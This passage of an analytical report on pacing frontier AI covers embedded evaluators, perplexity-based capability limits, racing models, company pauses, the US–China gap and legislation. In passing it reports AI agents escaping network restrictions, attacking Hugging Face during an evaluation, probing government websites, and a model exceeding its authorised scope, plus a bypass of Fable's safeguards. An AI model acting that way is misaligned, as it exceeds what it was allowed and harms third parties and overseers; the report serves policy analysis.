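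He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They saw the agreements as a retreat. One, Mikita Balesni, described auditors still negotiating over small improvements in access, which Altman had already promised in full. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

In a later post, Mowshowitz wrote that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company. He thinks this is because even a company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access costly and inconvenient.

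Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what the companies promised, but it is small. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), thinks six people cannot audit a frontier company. He points out that banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

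Permanent access matters for speed as well as trust. An evaluator who already has access can ask about strange traffic in the week it appears, while one who must first agree on a scope may arrive after the incident, as METR and Redwood did with Hugging Face. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are about as long as METR's middle estimate of its time horizon's doubling time, so Apollo's reports may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

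### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to decide in advance when developers should stop and check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

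OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would give each of these tokens a probability of 1 and score zero. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, e^(−L) is the geometric mean of these probabilities, or roughly the model's typical probability for the right token.

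| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next stage | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Perplexity has advantages as a warning signal. Developers can measure it on the pretrained model, before they train the model to act as an agent. A model that only predicts text probably has less scope to fake good behavior during a test. Perplexity also captures improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss.

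Perplexity's biggest weakness as a measure is that it covers only pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. A company facing such a limit could move its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which is the kind of response Goodhart's law predicts.

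Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they measure error per token and models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. For example, two equally good models might predict the same 100 characters of text with the same total error of 20. If one divides the text into 25 tokens and the other into 20, they score 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the error by the length of the text instead would give both the same score, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested roughly this approach. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data.

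Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor is 0.6, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.4, it removes only 22%. Equal drops in perplexity could therefore bring very different gains in ability, and Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps. He also doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, so developers can use the score to decide when to look for new dangers, but not to predict what those dangers will be.

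According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they broke it. Compliance would be difficult to check with the present scores. OpenAI calculates them on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Publishing the test text would let others repeat the calculation, but a company could then train on that text and improve its score without improving the model. Enforcing a limit would probably require evaluators inside each company who could run a secret test themselves, with more access than OpenAI has so far given.

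## Can one company or country slow down while its rivals do not?

A limit on perplexity would apply to every developer at once. Until such a limit exists, a company that thinks frontier AI is advancing too fast can slow only its own work, and its rivals may use the time to overtake it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could collectively agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. They have no such agreement, so each still decides alone how much speed to give up for safety.

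### Why developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

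A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

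s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
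|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity between them always raise the danger. The danger is also always higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak gambles by skipping precautions. If capabilities are public, the leader can only take precautions up to a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. A team that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore takes a tenth of full precautions.

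More rivals can also lower the danger. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 6, e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model assumes that the race has a single finish line and that each team chooses its precautions only once. AI companies, however, release one system after another, so they can watch their rivals and respond.

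### A slowdown that rivals can check

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two companies that shows how restraint breaks down. If both develop safely, each earns 59 points over the race. If both cut corners, each earns 68. If only one does, it earns 121.6 and the safe company earns 5.4. However, a company that cuts corners loses everything with probability p. With p at 30%, a company can expect these payoffs:

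| | Rival stays safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Company cuts corners | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Each company scores more points by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners, and each ends up with 47.6 points when it could have had 59.

Now suppose that the companies agree to stay safe and admit inspectors. If the inspectors catch a cheat early enough, the other company stops holding back too, and the cheat gets only 47.6. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating pays less than honesty when

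47.6q + 85.1(1 − q) < 59

which means that q must be above about 70%. If p is only 20%, q must be above 89%. Companies that think the danger is smaller therefore need better inspections to trust one another. If p is above about 52%, a company whose rival stays safe has no reason to cheat, even without inspections. Convincing evidence of danger can thus partly replace verification.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which two firms can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety improves faster. It is harder when new capabilities stay hidden inside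 a company for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals is dangerous. But the teams in their model cannot respond to one another, so a team can use the knowledge only to judge how hard it must push. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so knowledge also deters cheating. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores could have both effects, since rivals can see how close they are and could also use the scores to help check whether OpenAI had kept to a limit.

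### What restraint by one company achieves

Gan estimates how much one company can accomplish alone. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Let V be the reduction in cumulative danger from one more month of delay. A lab in a race accepts the month if

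V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of everything at stake. If the labs decided together, they would accept the month whenever V ≥ r, since moving in step leaves their odds unchanged. In Gan's example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half. The threshold is then about 8.3% for a racing lab and 0.25% for labs deciding together, so a delay has to remove 33 times as much danger before a racing lab will accept it.

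| | Time through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab almost stops its capability research | – | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on this research from 50% to 35%. By acting alone, the lab achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. If it cuts its share only to 10%, the chance of catastrophe is still 68%.

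The 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also keeps each lab's safety effort fixed, so a lab in the model cannot use a delay to move more staff to safety, which Anthropic says it did. The finding that one lab's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule, is more reliable than the exact percentages.

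A clear leader has a further reason to slow down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races throughout. The leader pauses because a disaster would end its profits and it can give up some of its lead.

### What the companies did

Anthropic's written policy on pausing also came to depend on whether the company had a lead. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a rewrite of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable for a company that fears being overtaken, but it removes the pledge when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and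 colleagues expect the leader to take the fewest precautions.

Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work later in the year.

| Step | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Stated cost | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Unclear | Release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
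| OpenAI, September | An agent evaded limits on internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | End date unclear | "Real competitive cost" | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Open-ended | Unclear | Internal use unclear |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A "substantial" delay | Smaller research runs and existing products |

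Axios reported OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such temporary changes a good first step in Fortune (2026), but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and companies needed to use the extra time to add serious controls.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, and it is less clear whether or when it ended. Press Trust of India reported that an agent's escape from network restrictions on 20 September had prompted the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 30 November it referred to the pause in the past tense but did not say whether or when the work had resumed. It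 had figures for its agents' performance on research tasks in October, so at least some agents were working by then, though perhaps not the most capable ones. The pause has probably ended in some form, but OpenAI's statement is too vague to confirm this.

The same statement included a complaint that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. That uncertainty also makes cheating tempting in the two-company game.

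Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects the public from its mistakes, but it slows development only if the company also stops using the model in its own research.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in development, so it is more plausibly a real slowdown. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining from November to January to hold itself to a higher standard, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most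 sensitive models harder to steal.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller research runs continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, though it has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse more reliably.

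Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify any of this, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. But it notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its investor prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's essay that the delay is real. Neither document can show whether Anthropic could have been ready in November anyway.

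### Whether the frontier slowed

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the top model on its capability index has kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A six-week delay can therefore take up most of the time a company's model would typically lead. Amodei has similarly said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competitors showed little sign of waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reposts news and commentary, so this is weaker evidence than Google's own announcements would be. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

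These releases show that frontier AI kept advancing while Anthropic, one of the leading companies, held back part of its work, but they cannot show what the delay achieved. A model that starts pretraining in January would reach customers months later, so any gap in Anthropic's releases would appear in 2027. Google also developed the Gemini 4 models before Anthropic announced the delay.

Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests that the frontier as a whole barely slowed. If he and Amodei are both roughly right, Anthropic loses weeks relative to its rivals to delay those capabilities by a few days. Any gains in security and monitoring, though, do not depend on what its rivals do.

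### Investors and the "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract employees and customers. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of such a practice to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

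If he is right, the trade-off is weaker than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where more safety always means less speed. Precautions that attract better researchers also raise capability, so a careful company may lose little ground.

There is some evidence that AI companies copy their rivals' safety commitments. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and it published its own proposals for limits within hours of Amodei's November essay. But OpenAI eventually gave the evaluators much less than it had promised. A company can adopt a policy that impresses job candidates and then apply it weakly. A long delay is also harder to copy than a new evaluation, because the copying company gives up time at the frontier.

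Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, since Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He points out that Amodei also says a company can set an example from second place. His objection is strong if, as he believes, the practices that spread are inadequate for the danger. If they greatly reduce the danger, some acceleration might be acceptable. Neither has measured both the acceleration and the reduction in danger.

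Financial incentives mostly encourage companies to move fast. A company with long-term contracts for chips has to pay for them whether or not it is training a new model. If agreements worth $517 billion, the upper estimate for Anthropic, were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $1 billion a week. During a six-week delay, the company could still use the chips to serve customers, so the $6 billion would not simply be wasted, and revenue may even rise at first. The pressure comes later, if customers leave for a rival's better model while the payments remain due.

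Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November, when it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Yet its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei described the delay, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not treat the six weeks as a cost, but it also notes that funds tracking the MSCI stock indexes had to buy the shares that day. Investors may also have expected Amodei's proposed legislation to protect established companies. One day's trading is therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would react if a delay let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

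Sceptics doubt that the companies want to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, on condition that the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. By November Anthropic had delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, which counts somewhat against that view. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide when it ends.

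### If the United States slowed down

American developers often say that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined this claim and found that a slowdown would be more compatible with an American lead than many people think.

ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones, based mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of public releases. The true gap may be around two months longer, because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Without American work to follow closely, Chinese developers would be about 13 to 14 months behind. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes training on the outputs of American models (distillation), buying training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and picking up research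 ideas.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. That should put them about 13 months ahead, but the institute found that Chinese developers can make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

According to ChinaTalk, a government could slow AI development by limiting companies' inputs or methods, such as their computing power or their use of AI in AI research. This would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability requires several times more computing power than the one before.

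The 16-fold advantage gives a rough idea of the cost. Sixteen is four doublings, so if four doublings produce a 13-month lead, each is worth a little over three months. The outcome then depends on what drafting recovers:

| American computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
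| Halved | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The middle column is probably closer to the truth, because a follower has less to copy as the leader's advantage shrinks. A limit that cut American computing power to a quarter would still halve the lead.

Delaying public releases, by contrast, may maintain or even widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models. If American companies keep each model for another six months before releasing it, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer to learn from it. But ChinaTalk does not regard this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. A company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying releases might do very little to slow AI down.

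Delayed releases also protect the lead only if Chinese developers learn mainly from released products. Delays would not stop them from learning through theft, published ideas and informal contacts between researchers. Delays would also help less if American companies had already made distillation much harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning offers less protection in coding, because customers can still see what the model does and test the code it writes.

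ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have relied most on American models in coding, and are closest to the United States there. It cites a campaign in which the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of 16 million exchanges with Claude, with a focus on coding agents. The exchanges show what MiniMax wanted to learn, but not how well it learned. Gradient Flow, by contrast, reports that the American lead in coding agents is large and does not appear to be shrinking. If Gradient Flow is right, the United States has more room to slow down in the area that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

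Estimates of the overall gap vary as well. Moonshot, a Chinese company, claims its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cybersecurity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House also says Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips, using data taken from American companies. Moonshot and the governments each have reasons to favour their own account, but the joint assessment is close to ChinaTalk's baseline.

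Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the strongest evidence that the United States could not slow down alone without losing its lead. It puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at only two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls on chip exports. If this is correct, halving American computing power could erase the entire lead. Asia Society also cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models, but that popularity partly reflects low prices. And if the gap narrowed because Chinese developers were following American ones, they might struggle to move ahead once they had nobody to follow.

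mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar argument about dependence, but adds that Chinese developers have pioneered several techniques that American companies now use. They would therefore keep making some progress alone. How much is the main uncertainty in the whole analysis, because nobody has observed Chinese AI development without American models to learn from.

American officials disagree about how to treat the country's lead over China. In recordings played on a Brookings podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trailing substantially, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose the "AI arms race". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If all of them delayed by six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead.

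Anthropic wants the United States to build a "commanding lead" by 2028 through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, but they could still work. A longer lead would give American developers more time for safety work, though it is uncertain whether they would use it that way. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies only if China keeps going, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone.

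A joint slowdown would preserve the lead, but it brings back the problem of cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that both countries can gain from mutual restraint, provided each has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. That response time shrinks during a pause, so inspections that are fast enough at the start may later be too slow.

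## Can governments act fast enough to matter?

Only governments can bind every developer in a country or make treaties with other countries. How fast they can act depends largely on whether they have to pass a law first. In June 2026 the US government used an existing power to take two of Anthropic's most capable models offline almost at once. The European Union had to write a new law, and needed more than five years before it could fine the developer of such a model.

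### From proposal to enforceable power

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, so lawmakers added some during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for new general-purpose models applied a year later. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models in August 2026. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task that AI could complete would have doubled nine times between the proposal and that date.

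American states have been faster, partly because their laws do less.

| Law | Proposed | Enforceable | Time taken | What it can compel | Power to stop training | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | Information, testing and safeguards, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher | No clear power | Yes, within the EU |
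| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Much the same, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | None | None |

The AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from sale, but the developer could probably keep using it to build the next one.

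California's twelve months don't include a failed first attempt. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California ended up with a weaker law almost two years after that bill was introduced. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes duties common to recent state laws, such as a transparency report for each new model and confidential reports of serious incidents. These duties help officials see what is happening but don't enable them to stop it.

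In the next California bill, State Senator Josh Becker wants major developers to devote a fixed percentage of their research spending to safety, publish the amounts and let outsiders verify them, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

Companies often adapt to laws before they can be fined, so counting the months to the first possible fine makes laws look slower than they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, though Meta refused to sign.

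### What Washington can do without Congress

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had planned a review of up to 90 days, then cut it to 30 after concerns about American competitiveness. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

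Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but suspended access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and both models went offline worldwide.

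The department lifted the controls after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls the first major use of export-control law against AI models themselves. While they were in force, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

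After June, developers had good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised the rules for testing models in August. It had still not published them when Conner wrote in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models the rules covered.

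The export order shows that a government can act within days, but it restricted only access to finished models. Anthropic could keep training new ones, and its American staff could presumably keep using the restricted models in their research.

The administration's later steps rely on cooperation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies don't have to publish the audits.

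On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Appointing auditors within three months of signing the accord would be faster than any of the laws in the table. But each company hires its own auditor, and the government has announced no penalty for missing the deadline.

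The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

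Powers to act quickly are of limited use if officials can't judge when to use them, and the US government has little capacity to check what it hears. Its testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The whole budget would pay for 25 people at the $400,000 a year that Karpf saw Anthropic offering for entry-level jobs. The centre also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

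### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but three serious bills were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

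| | Who tests models | Rules for release | Rules for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval for each advanced model | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Regulator can limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |

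The entry on recursive self-improvement comes from a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarise.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its regulator could make companies obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

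Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. With a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon would by then be about 23 times as long as when the Act passed. In the simple control model, the decision would therefore have to come before the gap reached about 4% of the point of no return. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before the government could use the Act to control the pace of development.

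A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams (2026). This would let lawmakers work out the details while development is paused. The bill's definition is its weakness, because it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to the sponsors' summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AI already exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others, so someone would have to decide which tasks count.

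Lawmakers can draft quickly. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The later stages are slower. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee.

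The November midterm elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

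The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what the core of a law should be, or on whether it should override state rules. A strong federal law is therefore possible in 2027, but it would probably need Trump's consent. States may act first, because the Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

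### A worked case: the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials, and defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day.

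The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in such a test with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

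Excluding some test results makes sense, because companies would have a reason to test less if every alarming result counted as an incident. But the bill could exclude only what stays inside the test environment and cover any agent that reaches someone else's computers. The drafters had the information to do this, because OpenAI had already said that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation.

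The revenue test creates another gap. If it applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt until it had sold well for a year, and by then its developer may have replaced it.

Even without these gaps, the deadlines would not have stopped the attack. The agents did much of the damage within 13 hours, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that they were probably its own. If the 15 days ran from then, the department might have learned of the attack on 4 August. Its order could have prevented a second attack, but OpenAI would have had to report the odd traffic it saw in May for the first to be prevented.

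At the end of November the bill was still in committee. If Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January, the department's rules will be due about eight and a half months after the bill's introduction. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Comparing the levers

The levers differ in how soon they work, whether they reach training or only release, and how easily a government can undo a mistake.

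| Lever | Speed | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | A rule takes days, but its effect on training may take months or years | Foreign developers | Easy to lift, but a country cannot recall chips it has sold |
| Export controls on models | Days | Access to finished models | Easy; the June order lasted 18 days |
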